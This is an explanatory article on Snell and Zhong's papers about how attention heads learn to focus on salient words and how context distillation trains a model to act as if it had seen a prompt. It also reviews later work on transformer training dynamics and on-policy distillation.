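# Ruiqi Zhong and Charlie Snell on how attention is learned and how prompts can be distilled into model weights

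## The two papers and the ideas they build on

Ruiqi Zhong and Charlie Snell are computer scientists who wrote two papers together at the University of California, Berkeley, about what language models learn in training. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words given other words. Training sets its parameters, the numbers its behavior depends on. Their 2021 paper is about attention, which lets a model draw more heavily on some words of its input than on others. Their 2022 paper is about prompts, the instructions and examples a user puts before a question, and a way to keep a prompt's effect after the prompt is removed.

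### Authors, dates and publication

Snell and Zhong contributed equally to *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021), which they wrote with Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. The four asked why a model often learns to attend to salient words, those that most influence its output, even though its training objective does not explicitly reward this. Their explanation is based on knowledge to translate individual words (KTIW), the model's knowledge that a given input word goes with a given output word.

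A year later, in *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) asked whether a model can keep the gains it gets from a prompt, or from writing out its reasoning, after both are removed. Their method, context distillation, trains a model to reproduce the answers it gave with certain context when that context is absent. Zhong is the last author, a position that in computer science usually goes to whoever supervised the work.

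Both papers appear to have remained preprints. Snell's web page lists a conference or workshop for most of his other papers but not for these two. According to the 2021 paper's final section, "Reasons to Reject", almost all of its reviewers objected to the assumption that information about a word stays at that word's position inside the model. Snell and Zhong concede there that the assumption is not literally true but defend it as a useful approximation.

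Zhong later worked on using language models to explain data, including a 2022 paper with the same three colleagues on describing in words how two collections of text differ. He has also worked on helping people oversee language models, and he co-authored Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers paper, on filters that guard a model against attempts to make it break its safety rules. His Google Scholar profile lists his affiliation as Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

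Snell worked with Zhong as a Berkeley undergraduate, stayed for a doctorate under Klein, spent time as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, and then joined the company Cursor to train coding agents. His dissertation of May 2026, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), returns to context distillation and pairs it with sleep-time compute, in which a model works on a document before anyone has asked a question about it. Klein chaired the dissertation committee and Steinhardt sat on it, so the committee's approval is not quite as independent as a conference's review would have been.

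### Training by gradient descent

A model usually starts with random parameters. During training, it receives an input and assigns probabilities to the possible outputs. The training program uses these probabilities to compute a loss, a single number that is large when the model does badly. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1.

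The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry says how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over many examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already had its main training, usually with a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

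A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current parameters, so how one parameter moves depends on the current values of the others. For example, a toy model has two parameters, a and b, and outputs their product ab. The correct output is 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)². The gradient is −2b(1 − ab) for a and −2a(1 − ab) for b. If training starts at a = 0.1 and b = 0, changing a alone cannot alter the output, so the gradient for a is zero and only b moves. With a learning rate of 0.1, b rises to 0.02 in the first step. From the next step on, a has a nonzero gradient and moves too. If training starts at a = 0 and b = 0, both gradients are zero and neither parameter ever moves, although a = 1 and b = 1 would solve the task.

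The 2021 paper is about training dynamics, meaning the order and manner in which a model's parameters change during training. Real models have far more than two parameters, and random starting values make an exact standstill unlikely. But they have the same dependence, in that one part of a model may have nothing to learn from until another part has learned something.

### Attention in a translation model

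Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described attention for machine translation in a 2015 paper. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the input sentence and produces a hidden state, a list of numbers, for each word. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time, and attention determines how much it draws on each of the encoder's hidden states to write each word.

Take the German sentence "Der Hund schläft", which in English is "The dog sleeps". The decoder has written "The" and has to produce the next word. It holds a state of its own, s, which reflects what it has written so far. For each input position l, with hidden state hₗ, the model computes a score, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to take an average:

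aₗ = sᵀWhₗ

αₗ = exp(aₗ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

c = Σₗ αₗhₗ

W is a table of parameters that training adjusts. The attention weights αₗ sum to one and determine how much each input position contributes when the model produces an output word. Suppose the scores are 0 for "Der", 2 for "Hund" and 0 for "schläft". Then "Hund" has a weight of about 0.79, and the other two words share the remaining 0.21 equally. The context vector c is the weighted average of the hidden states, so it consists mostly of the hidden state for "Hund". Another small network uses c and the decoder's state to assign a probability to every word in the English vocabulary, ideally giving "dog" the highest.

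Early in training, the three scores are roughly equal, so each word has a weight of about one third and "Hund" counts no more than the others. The training data contain only pairs of sentences, with no labels matching "Hund" to "dog". Gradient descent must adjust the hidden states, the table W and the final network together, using only the loss on the output word. These depend on each other much as a and b do in the toy model, and it is not obvious in advance which should change first, or why the weight should end up on "Hund" at all.

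The encoder in the 2021 paper is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. Each hidden state therefore reflects mainly the word at its own position but also contains some information about the words around it, which is what the reviewers objected to. One set of attention weights, with its own W, is an attention head. The models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers, which have many heads in each of many layers, and later heads read states that earlier heads have already mixed. A single head on top of an LSTM is far simpler, so the four researchers could hope to analyze its training on paper, but their conclusions may not apply to larger systems.

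Attention weights also attracted interest because people can read them. Researchers disagreed about whether the weights explain a model's output, for example whether the word "dreadful" explains why a model labels a film review negative when most of the weight is on that word. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed such explanations in their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Much of that debate was about models that had already been trained. Snell, Zhong and their colleagues asked how training had produced the weights.

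### Prompts, in-context examples and scratchpads

Large language models work by continuing a text. They process it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute probabilities for each new token from all the text before it. This preceding text is called the context, and its maximum length is the context window.

A prompt makes use of this. A model given only a film review may write more of the review, since nothing indicates that anyone wants it classified. If the instruction "Say whether this review is positive or negative" comes first, the most likely continuation becomes one of those two words. The user can also add in-context examples, such as two other reviews with their correct labels, to give the model a pattern to continue. These examples don't change the model's parameters, though people often describe the model as learning from them. The next user, whose context lacks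 the examples, gets the same model as before.

So the model has to process the prompt again with every question. Snell and colleagues point out that instructions and written reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the actual input, and that it is unclear how to use material that does not fit into the context window. In his dissertation, Snell makes a related complaint about computation at the time of answering in general. It makes the user wait, and it repeats the same work across related questions because it treats each prompt independently.

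A scratchpad is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Maxwell Nye and colleagues proposed the term in 2021, and "chain of thought" is a common name for much the same practice. To add 48 and 75, a model with a scratchpad might write that 8 + 5 is 13, so the last digit is 3 with 1 to carry, then that 4 + 7 + 1 is 12, before answering 123. This helps because a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation in total. Later steps can also attend to the carried 1 instead of working it out again. The written steps also give a person a record to check.

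Snell and colleagues compare internalizing a prompt to learning to type a friend's phone number. At first one has to recall the digits and hunt for each key, but with enough repetition the typing becomes automatic. The comparison fits the outward change, since the same response comes faster and with less in view, but it is a weaker account of what happens inside the model. Here, a model has internalized a prompt if it keeps the behaviour after the prompt is removed, whether or not it still goes through anything like the old steps.

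### Ordinary distillation

Context distillation adapts an older technique called distillation, for which the 2022 paper cites 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a large model that may be accurate but needs a lot of computation to run, and the student is a smaller model. The teacher labels a collection of inputs, so people don't have to, and gradient descent trains the student to give the same outputs.

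The student can copy the teacher in more or less detail. Say the teacher gives a film review a probability of 0.8 of being positive and 0.2 of being negative. A hard label keeps only the winner, "positive". A soft label keeps both numbers, and so tells the student that this was a fairly close case. With soft labels the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities Q are from the teacher's probabilities P:

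KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible outputs. If the student still gives each output a probability of 0.5 on this review, the divergence is about 0.19, using natural logarithms. It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

In ordinary distillation, the student has something to learn because its parameters differ from the teacher's. Snell and colleagues instead start with two identical copies of one model and give the teacher more context than the student, so the student learns from the difference that context makes to the teacher's output.

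### What a model can represent, what it learns, and what it does when prompted

A model can represent a behaviour if some setting of its parameters would produce it. Whether such a setting exists depends on the model's design and size, not on training. The toy model can represent the correct answer because setting a = 1 and b = 1 would produce it.

A model that can represent a behaviour may still not learn it. Gradient descent has to reach suitable parameter values from the starting ones, with the data and number of steps available, and from a = 0 and b = 0 it never does. When a trained model fails a task, the failure alone does not show whether the design rules the task out or training failed to find a solution. A bigger model may help in the first case, while a new starting point or a different order of examples might be enough in the second. The 2021 paper is about this gap between what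 a model can represent and what it learns.

A prompted behaviour is one that a model shows only while certain text is in its context. It depends partly on training, since a model with random parameters would not follow an instruction, but it also depends on the prompt. Removing the prompt and asking again shows what the parameters do alone. The 2022 paper is about changing the parameters so that the model shows the behaviour without the prompt.

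Some prompted behaviours may be impossible to distil into a model's weights. A model that adds long numbers correctly on a scratchpad can carry out each step and read its own notes. To give the answer immediately, it must do the whole sum in the computation available before its first token. Whether any setting of its parameters would allow this is again a question about what a network of that size can represent.

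## How a model learns which words to attend to

### Accurate models can attend to irrelevant words

A classifier trained in the usual way on film reviews tends to attend to words like "dreadful", but it could be accurate without doing so. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) and Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2020) built accurate text classifiers that attend to irrelevant words. Classifiers can reach low loss with either pattern, so low loss cannot explain why ordinary training so often leads to attention on salient words.

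The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions is partly about the same point. Jain and Wallace argued that the weights explain little, partly because very different weights can often give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a prediction can have more than one explanation, and that whether attention weights count as one depends on what the explanation is for.

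### Word associations first, attention second

Snell and colleagues trace attention on salient words to KTIW, for example the knowledge that "Hund" goes with "dog", or that "dreadful" goes with the label "negative". They measure it with a lexical probe, which is the probability the model would give the correct output if it attended to one input position only. In the notation used above for translation, the probe at position l is

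βₗ = N(hₗ, s)ᵧ

where N is the final network, hₗ the hidden state at that position, s the decoder's state and y the correct output word. Suppose the model has to write "dog", and the probe is 0.05 at "Der", 0.6 at "Hund" and 0.1 at "schläft". Moving attention to "Hund" will then usually lower the loss, so gradient descent moves it there.

On this account, training has two stages. While the attention weights are still roughly uniform, the model learns KTIW from which words occur together. Attention then shifts to the positions where the probe's value is high. In a real training run, the stages overlap.

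Xiaobing Sun and Wei Lu made nearly the same argument for binary classification in 2020, in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and call Sun and Lu's analysis of that case subtler than their own. The 2021 paper extends the argument to translation and uses it to predict when training will fail.

### A classifier with three parameters

A toy classifier shows why the stages come in this order. Its vocabulary has two words, 0 and 1, and a sequence is positive if it contains a 1. The training set consists of {0, 0}, which is negative, and {0, 1}, which is positive. The classifier has a score b₀ for word 0, a score b₁ for word 1, and an attention weight p on word 1 when both words are present. It therefore gives the negative sequence a score of b₀ and the positive sequence a score of (1 − p)b₀ + pb₁. Training should lower the negative sequence's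 score and raise the positive one's, so the loss is the difference:

L = b₀ − [(1 − p)b₀ + pb₁] = p(b₀ − b₁)

If gradient descent takes very small steps, the parameters change at these rates:

db₀/dt = −p

db₁/dt = p

dp/dt = b₁ − b₀

Let training start at b₀ = b₁ = 0 and p = 0.5. The rate for p is zero, so attention stands still, while the gap b₁ − b₀ grows at a rate of 2p = 1. Attention starts to move only when there is a gap. Solving the equations gives p = ½ cosh(√2 t) and a gap of sinh(√2 t)/√2. At time 0.1 the gap has reached 0.10, but p has risen only to 0.505. It reaches 1, which is full attention on the keyword, at about time 0.93. (Nothing in the toy equations stops p there, as a real attention mechanism would.)

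With bad initial values, the same equations shift attention in the wrong direction. If b₀ starts at 10 and b₁ at −10, the classifier treats word 0 as the positive word, and p falls at first.

The toy model also shows why the loss does not determine the attention. If b₀ = −K, b₁ = 3K and p = 0.5, the negative sequence scores −K, the positive sequence scores K, and the loss is −2K. Raising K lowers the loss without limit while the attention stays uniform. Gradient descent from equal scores never reaches this solution, because the growing gap between b₀ and b₁ also pushes up p.

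### The proxy model and IBM Model 1

The toy classifier has only one informative word to find. A translation model has to learn thousands of associations from whole sentences. To approximate how it does this early in training, Snell and colleagues use a proxy model with three simplifications. It replaces attention with a plain average, replaces each hidden state with an embedding (a list of numbers for the word alone), and reduces the final network to a single table W, ignoring what the decoder has already written. For an input of n words, its output probabilities are

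softmax((1/n) Σₗ We(xₗ))

where e(xₗ) is the embedding of the word at position l, and softmax is the step that exponentiates scores and scales them to sum to one. Word order makes no difference to the proxy, and it gives the same probabilities at every output position. It can only use the input's bag of words to predict the output's bag of words.

What it learns first depends on a table of counts. For each sentence pair, take every input word i and every output word o, and add 1/n to the entry C(i, o). Snell and colleagues calculate that, with random embeddings of very high dimension, the score for o given i starts to change at the rate

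2 × [C(i, o) − the average of C(i, o′) over all output words o′]

The 1/n appears because each input word makes up that share of the average. The factor of 2 appears because W and the embeddings contribute equally. Random embeddings in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an update for one word barely affects another. The score for "dog" given "Hund" therefore rises if "Hund" co-occurs with "dog" more than with the average output word.

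IBM Model 1, a statistical method that Peter Brown and colleagues published in 1993, also starts from the table C. It is used to work out which input word is responsible for each output word. It divides each row of the table by its total to estimate how input words translate, then uses those estimates to align the sentences. The derivation covers only the first instant of the proxy's training, so how long the similarity lasts in a real model has to be tested by experiment.

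### How closely attention follows the probe

Snell and colleagues trained each model once normally and once with its attention frozen at uniform. They then checked how often the normal model's most attended position was among the top 5% of positions ranked by the frozen model's probe. This happened in 53% of cases on IMDB film reviews, against 5% by chance, and in 31% on Multi30k, a set of image captions to translate from English to German, against 7% by chance. For the classification data, they also ran the reverse test, freezing everything except the attention layer at random values. On IMDB, the attention learned this way matched normal attention in only 9% of cases. Evidently, a model can learn word associations without learned attention much more easily than it can learn attention without learned word associations.

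These figures slightly overstate the support for the theory, because agreement with the frozen model rises and then falls during training, and the paper reports the maximum. The agreement is also mostly on the top word. Across all positions, the rank correlation is about 0.13 on IMDB and 0.08 on Multi30k, where zero would mean no relation.

The researchers retrained each model from a new random start and recorded its accuracy when its attention first matched the original model's better than the frozen probe did. On IMDB that accuracy was 87%, close to the final 90%. On Multi30k it was 43%, compared with a final 66%. Simple word associations thus explain much of the attention in film reviews, but much less of it in translation.

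The frozen probe also agrees with a gradient-based measure of each word's influence on the output in 62% of cases on IMDB. According to the paper, the model attends to salient words because it first learns to "translate" a word like "dreadful" into a label, and this association then draws attention to the word.

### Copying permutations

The best evidence comes from the seemingly trivial task of copying an input that is always some ordering of the same 40 words. A three-word version shows why the task is difficult. If 30 sentences each contain A, B and C in some order, every input word co-occurs with every output word in every sentence. Each sentence adds 1/3 to every entry in the table of co-occurrence counts, so every entry is 10. If each sentence instead contains two of the three words, with each pair appearing equally often, each word has its highest count with its own copy.

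| Input word | Counts with outputs A, B, C when sentences contain all three words | Counts with outputs A, B, C when sentences contain two of the three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 5 |
| B | 10, 10, 10 | 5, 10, 5 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | 5, 5, 10 |

With the flat table, the proxy model has nothing to learn, and the theory predicts that attention will be hard to learn too. Snell and colleagues trained the real model from 20 random starts. It sometimes failed to learn the 40-word task and learned it more slowly when it succeeded. When they drew 40 words at random from 60 for each input, it succeeded every time. The 60-word task includes every sequence in the 40-word task, so a model that can represent the larger task can represent the smaller one, and the failures must come from training.

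But some runs on the 40-word task succeeded even though they had no useful counts to learn from. So KTIW helps attention to form but is not strictly necessary. These runs were probably lucky, because random starting parameters make the attention slightly uneven, and in some runs it may favor the right words.

An experiment with several heads supports this. The researchers labeled a single head's starting values good if training succeeded from them and bad if it failed, then used these starts to build models with eight heads. Models with eight bad starts usually failed to learn, but one good start among the eight was usually enough. With eight random starts, the model nearly always learned. One head can represent copying, so the other seven help by giving training more chances to succeed. If half of all starts were bad, all eight would be bad only 0.4% of the time.

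### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that information about a word stays at that word's position. Snell and colleagues tested this on sequences of 40 words that were positive if they contained one keyword. They held attention uniform and tracked which positions gave the classifier evidence for a positive label. Early in training, the keyword's position gave the strongest evidence. After long training, the last position did, and the keyword's position gave no more than average. This shift is possible because an LSTM can carry information about the keyword forward in its running state, and under uniform attention evidence counts equally at every position. The assumption is reasonable for early training but wrong later, which fits the rise and fall in the agreement figures.

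A further assumption is that attention weights are free variables that can move wherever the probe is high, but the model has to compute them from its hidden states. The researchers asked the model to output 40 words from the 60-word vocabulary in a fixed scrambled order. The count table is the same as for plain copying, so KTIW is just as easy to learn. The model learned plain copying within 300 steps but always failed at the scrambled version, because attention that moves through the input in order is much easier for an LSTM to learn. So KTIW is not sufficient for learning attention either.

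The best attention does not always go to the position where the probe is highest. Suppose there are three possible outputs, of which the first is correct. Position 1 gives them scores of 0, 0 and 0, position 2 gives 0, −10 and 5, and position 3 gives 0, 5 and −10. The probe is 1/3 at position 1 and below 0.01 at the others. But averaging the scores from positions 2 and 3 gives 0, −2.5 and −2.5, which raises the probability of the correct output to about 0.86. The best attention therefore ignores position 1. Such cases seem rare in practice. In a variant of the Multi30k model where the researchers could calculate the best attention exactly, it agreed with the probe in 53% of cases.

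The reviewers' complaint about locality was therefore correct. "Reasons to Reject" responds to it, and Zhong evidently wrote the response, since it is in the first person singular and cites a 2019 paper by Zhong as the writer's own. Zhong compares the assumption to friction, which is only an aggregate of electromagnetic forces at the microscopic level but is still useful to engineers, and argues that a theory should be judged by what it explains and predicts. The permutation result is a good argument for this view, because Zhong had expected the model to copy permutations every time, the theory implied otherwise, and the experiment confirmed its prediction. But engineers also know fairly well when the friction approximation breaks down, whereas this theory did not predict the scrambled-order failure.

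### Attention learning in transformers

Later research has found the same order of learning in small transformers, often with proofs, but the two stages are less distinct with several heads or harder tasks. The one-layer transformers in much of this work fit the theory better than an LSTM in one respect, because their attention acts directly on word embeddings, which keeps information about each word at that word's position.

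In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) assumed, without testing it, that the output layer learns much faster than attention. Under that assumption, they proved that attention moves from common words towards words specific to one prediction.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived the order from the training equations. Their simplified model must find the one relevant token among n tokens, each a list of d numbers, and learn how to transform it into the answer. At the start the transformation is zero, so attention gets no useful gradient. The transformation improves slowly because the relevant token has only 1/n of the attention. Once it has improved a little, attention starts to shift toward the relevant token, and each then speeds up the other. The loss therefore plateaus for a long time, then drops suddenly. The plateau's length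 is roughly proportional to n√d, and repeating the relevant token B times in the input shortens it by a factor of about B. A two-layer transformer with four heads showed the same tendencies, though with different exponents.

Learning is slow at first because averaging dilutes the signal. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2026) study a related classification task. They show that a classifier that averages all tokens needs a signal that grows with √n, while one with well-chosen attention needs a signal that grows only with log n. In their task, two gradient steps are enough to partly align the attention parameters with the signal.

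Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) study the closest match to the toy classifier in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*. Their one-layer transformer has to tell whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol. When they trained all parameters together, the output weights separated the symbol from the rest before attention changed. They then trained the parts in turn, using 50 symbols. Training attention for one step and then the output layer reached 76% accuracy on new strings. Training the output layer for one step, attention for one step, and then the output layer again reached 100%. They also prove that if attention starts out uniform, the attention-first schedule must fail for some target symbol, whatever the initial output weights.

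In Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments, output-first training matched joint training on five of six tasks. On the sixth, where the string had to contain both of two symbols and the model had four heads, joint training reached 99%, output-first training 93%, and training attention alone 94%. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the random output weights of some heads already favored a target symbol, so attention had a learning signal from the start. The eight-head copying models probably benefited from similar luck.

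Attention may also settle first on different tokens than the 2021 account describes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next token in random sequences. The embeddings and output layer again changed first, while attention stayed almost frozen. Attention then moved to the most frequent token, lost that focus as the embeddings changed, and repeated the cycle for less frequent tokens, so two stages are too few to describe the training. They saw similar shifts on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where attention from the word "continue" went to whitespace before settling on "continue" itself.

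Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) also found that simpler statistics come first. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, a two-layer transformer first learned a rule based on nearby tokens, then plateaued, then abruptly switched to an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. But *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) contains evidence against separate stages. In that paper, a transformer with full context came to resemble models limited to 4, 8 and then 12 tokens, which suggests that it learned each attention pattern together with its associated features.

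Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. Their transformer reads 16 numbers and has to output the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. Normally the loss stays on a plateau before it drops. The plateau disappeared when they supplied the attention weights and embeddings from a trained model, but it remained when they instead supplied the trained network that follows attention, or the trained embeddings and output layer. If learning attention only required the output side to be in place, the last two transplants should have helped.

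The task itself may explain this. Knowing one number in a pair barely helps predict the sum, since it rules out only one of the 17 possible answers. The model therefore has hardly any KTIW to learn, and the count table is nearly as flat as it is for permutations. The 2021 theory would then predict a long plateau, although it cannot explain how the model eventually leaves it. The first output is a copy of the first input, and the model learns it early. Long multiplication, which transformers also struggle to learn, raises similar difficulties.

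Attention may also fail to concentrate on the salient words even when the output layer has learned its task. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) varied how fast the attention parameters learn relative to the output parameters. In their simplified model, the loss went to zero at every ratio. Nearly all the attention ended up on the relevant tokens when the attention parameters learned 100 times faster, but it stayed close to uniform when they learned 100 times slower. A fast output layer can remove most of the loss by itself, which leaves little gradient to change attention.

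Vashisht and Ramaswamy found the same effect on HateXplain, a set of posts in which people marked the words relevant to a hate-speech label. With ordinary training, the model did not put most of its attention on the marked words in any of the examples, by the paper's measure. When attention learned 30 times faster, the model did so in 43.5% of them, while test accuracy barely changed, from 55.7% to 56.9%. Attention on relevant words therefore depends on the learning rates as well as the data. The researchers caution that sharper attention does not make the weights a trustworthy explanation of the model's reasoning.

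## Training a model to act as if it had seen a prompt

Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's text does not have the same effect as prompting, even though it is the obvious way to put the prompt into the model's weights. Fine-tuning makes texts like the prompt more likely, whereas prompting changes the probabilities of what comes after the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, although it will continue the count once someone begins it.

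Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation to get the effect of prompting without the prompt. In their 2022 paper, Snell and colleagues credit this work and that of two other groups. In 2021 Zirui Wang and colleagues had a language model write both the inputs and the labels of a training set, so nobody had to annotate data. In 2022 Eunbi Choi and colleagues distilled fixed prompts under the name "prompt injection", which now usually refers to a kind of attack. In Askell's and Choi's versions, the student sees the bare input and copies the teacher's entire output. Snell and colleagues let the developer choose what the student sees and which part of the output it copies, so their procedure also covers training examples and written reasoning.

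### The four parts of the method

The developer supplies an input distribution, a teacher template, a student template and an answer extractor. The input distribution is a source of raw inputs, such as film reviews. These inputs can come from a rule, a pool of unlabeled text, or the model itself, which writes new inputs after seeing a few. The teacher template places each input in a full prompt with instructions, explanations and examples. The student template places the same input in a shorter prompt or presents it alone. The answer extractor selects the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn, which can be the whole output or only the final answer without the reasoning.

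Write T(x) and S(x) for the teacher's and the student's prompts for an input x, and f for the answer extractor. The teacher reads T(x) and writes an output y. Training then raises the probability that the student, after reading S(x), answers f(y). As a loss to minimize, this is

L(θ) = E[−log P_θ(f(y) | S(x))]

where E is the average over inputs and teacher outputs, and θ stands for the student's parameters. The teacher's parameters stay fixed at the values from which the student starts.

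The student template has to leave out whatever the student should internalize. *P^2O* (2026) tests this on a 4-billion-parameter model trained with auxiliary prompts. The model reached 65.2% accuracy with context distillation, but when the prompts stayed in the student's input during training, it came to depend on them and scored 55.6% without them.

Snell and colleagues use soft labels instead of hard labels from single sampled outputs, and minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student at each token. Storing a probability for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 would take a lot of memory, so they draw 100 tokens from the teacher's distribution and use their frequencies. A token with probability 0.8 appears about 80 times, while one with probability 0.001 usually doesn't appear.

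The method can distill several contexts in two ways. Simultaneous distillation trains one student on the sum of the losses for all the contexts, so their combined length can exceed the context window. Sequential distillation trains on one context at a time, starting each round from the previous student, so a later instruction can overwrite an earlier one.

### Instructions, explanations and task numbers

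Most of the 2022 tests used Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model that Snell and colleagues had trained to follow written task descriptions. In the first test, the teacher received a task description with two good and two bad sample answers, while the student received only the input. Rouge-L measured how much their answers overlapped with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student scored 9.0 before distillation, when it had no information about the task, and 34.7 afterwards. The teacher scored 43.4, so distillation closed about three quarters of the gap between them, and the student processed 11.1 times fewer tokens.

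The second test asked whether a student can learn from explanations of why the sample answers were right or wrong. For each of ten tasks, the researchers calculated how much the explanations improved the teacher and how much distillation improved the student. The two gains had a correlation of 0.75. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both gains subtract the same baseline, the model's score without explanations. If that score is too low on one task, both gains look larger. If the baseline, teacher and student scores were independent and had equal variance, this subtraction alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. Scores on the same task are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The choice of tasks may also have raised the correlation, since the researchers picked five for which explanations helped the teacher most and five for which they helped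 little.

In the third test, the student had to associate numbers with instructions. For example, it saw "[0]" and an input, while the teacher saw the full instruction for task 0. After distilling four classification tasks this way, the researchers shuffled the numbers and distilled again. They then measured accuracy with the correct number and with a wrong one. With a wrong number, the student should do a different task, so its accuracy on the original task should be low.

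When each number appeared only with its own task's inputs, accuracy was 68% with the correct number and 61% with a wrong one. The student had learned to recognize the task from the kind of text it received, so it relied little on the number. When every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks, the text no longer identified the task, and accuracy was 70% with the correct number and 16% with a wrong one. Some of the problem remained in a task about story titles, where the student still scored 44% with the wrong number. What a student internalizes therefore depends on the inputs as well as the prompt. Tests with only correct numbers would have shown almost no difference between the two students.

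### Training examples and edited facts

A user with a few labeled examples can put them in the prompt or train on them. Snell and colleagues compared distillation with direct training using Incoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter code model, on SPIDER, a dataset of English questions about databases and the matching SQL queries. With eight examples per database, the prompted teacher got 28.2% of new queries right and the distilled student got 27.9%. Direct gradient descent on the eight examples reached 18.9%.

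Distillation and direct training both use gradient descent, but distillation had much more to train on. The model wrote 4,096 new inputs, the teacher answered them, and the student trained on them in batches of 16, for 256 updates. Direct training made 25 passes over a single batch of eight examples, for 25 updates, at a tenth of the learning rate. (The researchers reported its best pass, which works in its favor.) The result therefore shows that a model can turn eight examples into useful training data, but not that distillation would outperform direct training with equal data and computation.

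*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) starts from only three example questions. It splits a long context into separate rules, has a model write questions to which some of the rules apply, and gives the teacher only those rules. The training loss is close to the 2022 one, except that it keeps the teacher's 100 most likely tokens instead of 100 random draws. On tasks such as pricing a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, *SIEVE* beat distillation from a teacher that was given every rule each time, using the same amount of training data.

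Simultaneous distillation should also let a model learn from more examples than its context window can hold. Snell and colleagues tested this on four databases for which only four examples fit. They kept four examples in the student's prompt and distilled from random sets of four drawn from eight. Accuracy rose slightly, from 14.2% (±0.8) to 16.2% (±0.6).

The last of these tests distilled a false fact. Suppose the teacher's prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that unrelated facts have not changed. The student should prefer "Rome" however the question is worded, but still place the Louvre in Paris. Across 34 such edits, the student preferred the new answer for 79% of rephrased questions, up from 34%, but its score on unrelated facts fell from 80% to 48%. The prompted teacher scored 58% on those facts, so about two thirds of the fall was already in the teacher, and distillation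 added the rest.

### Learning from the student's own answers

Ye, Dong and colleagues criticize the 2022 method on two grounds in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). First, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote but later has to continue its own text, so an early mistake puts it in a position that training never covered. Second, the 2022 method uses the forward KL loss, KL(teacher‖student), which penalizes a student heavily for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. A student that cannot copy the teacher exactly may spread its probability too widely and produce poor answers.

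Their method, on-policy context distillation, has the student write an answer without the prompt. A teacher that sees the prompt then computes its own probabilities at every position in that answer, and training reduces the reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher). Suppose the teacher gives two good answers probability 0.495 each and a bad answer 0.01. Student A gives them 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, while student B gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Reverse KL is lower for B (0.63 versus 0.78), which almost always gives the same good answer. Forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), is lower for A (0.31 versus 1.59), even though A gives the bad answer 30% of the time.

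Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this on medical exam questions, using a system prompt that another method had optimized for the task. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No prompt | Prompted | Distilled on teacher's text | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

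When the prompt was for recognizing harmful text, on-policy distillation also won two of three comparisons and lost the third by 0.2 points. It caused less forgetting too. A student that learned that prompt on-policy scored about four points higher on the medical questions than one that learned it from the teacher's text.

Every distilled student in the table beat the prompted model it was trained to imitate, so training must have done more than reproduce the prompt's effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that in their math and game experiments, the student benefits from training on problems the prompted model was never given. In those experiments, they also picked whichever saved version of each student had the highest test accuracy, which favors trained models over a prompted one.

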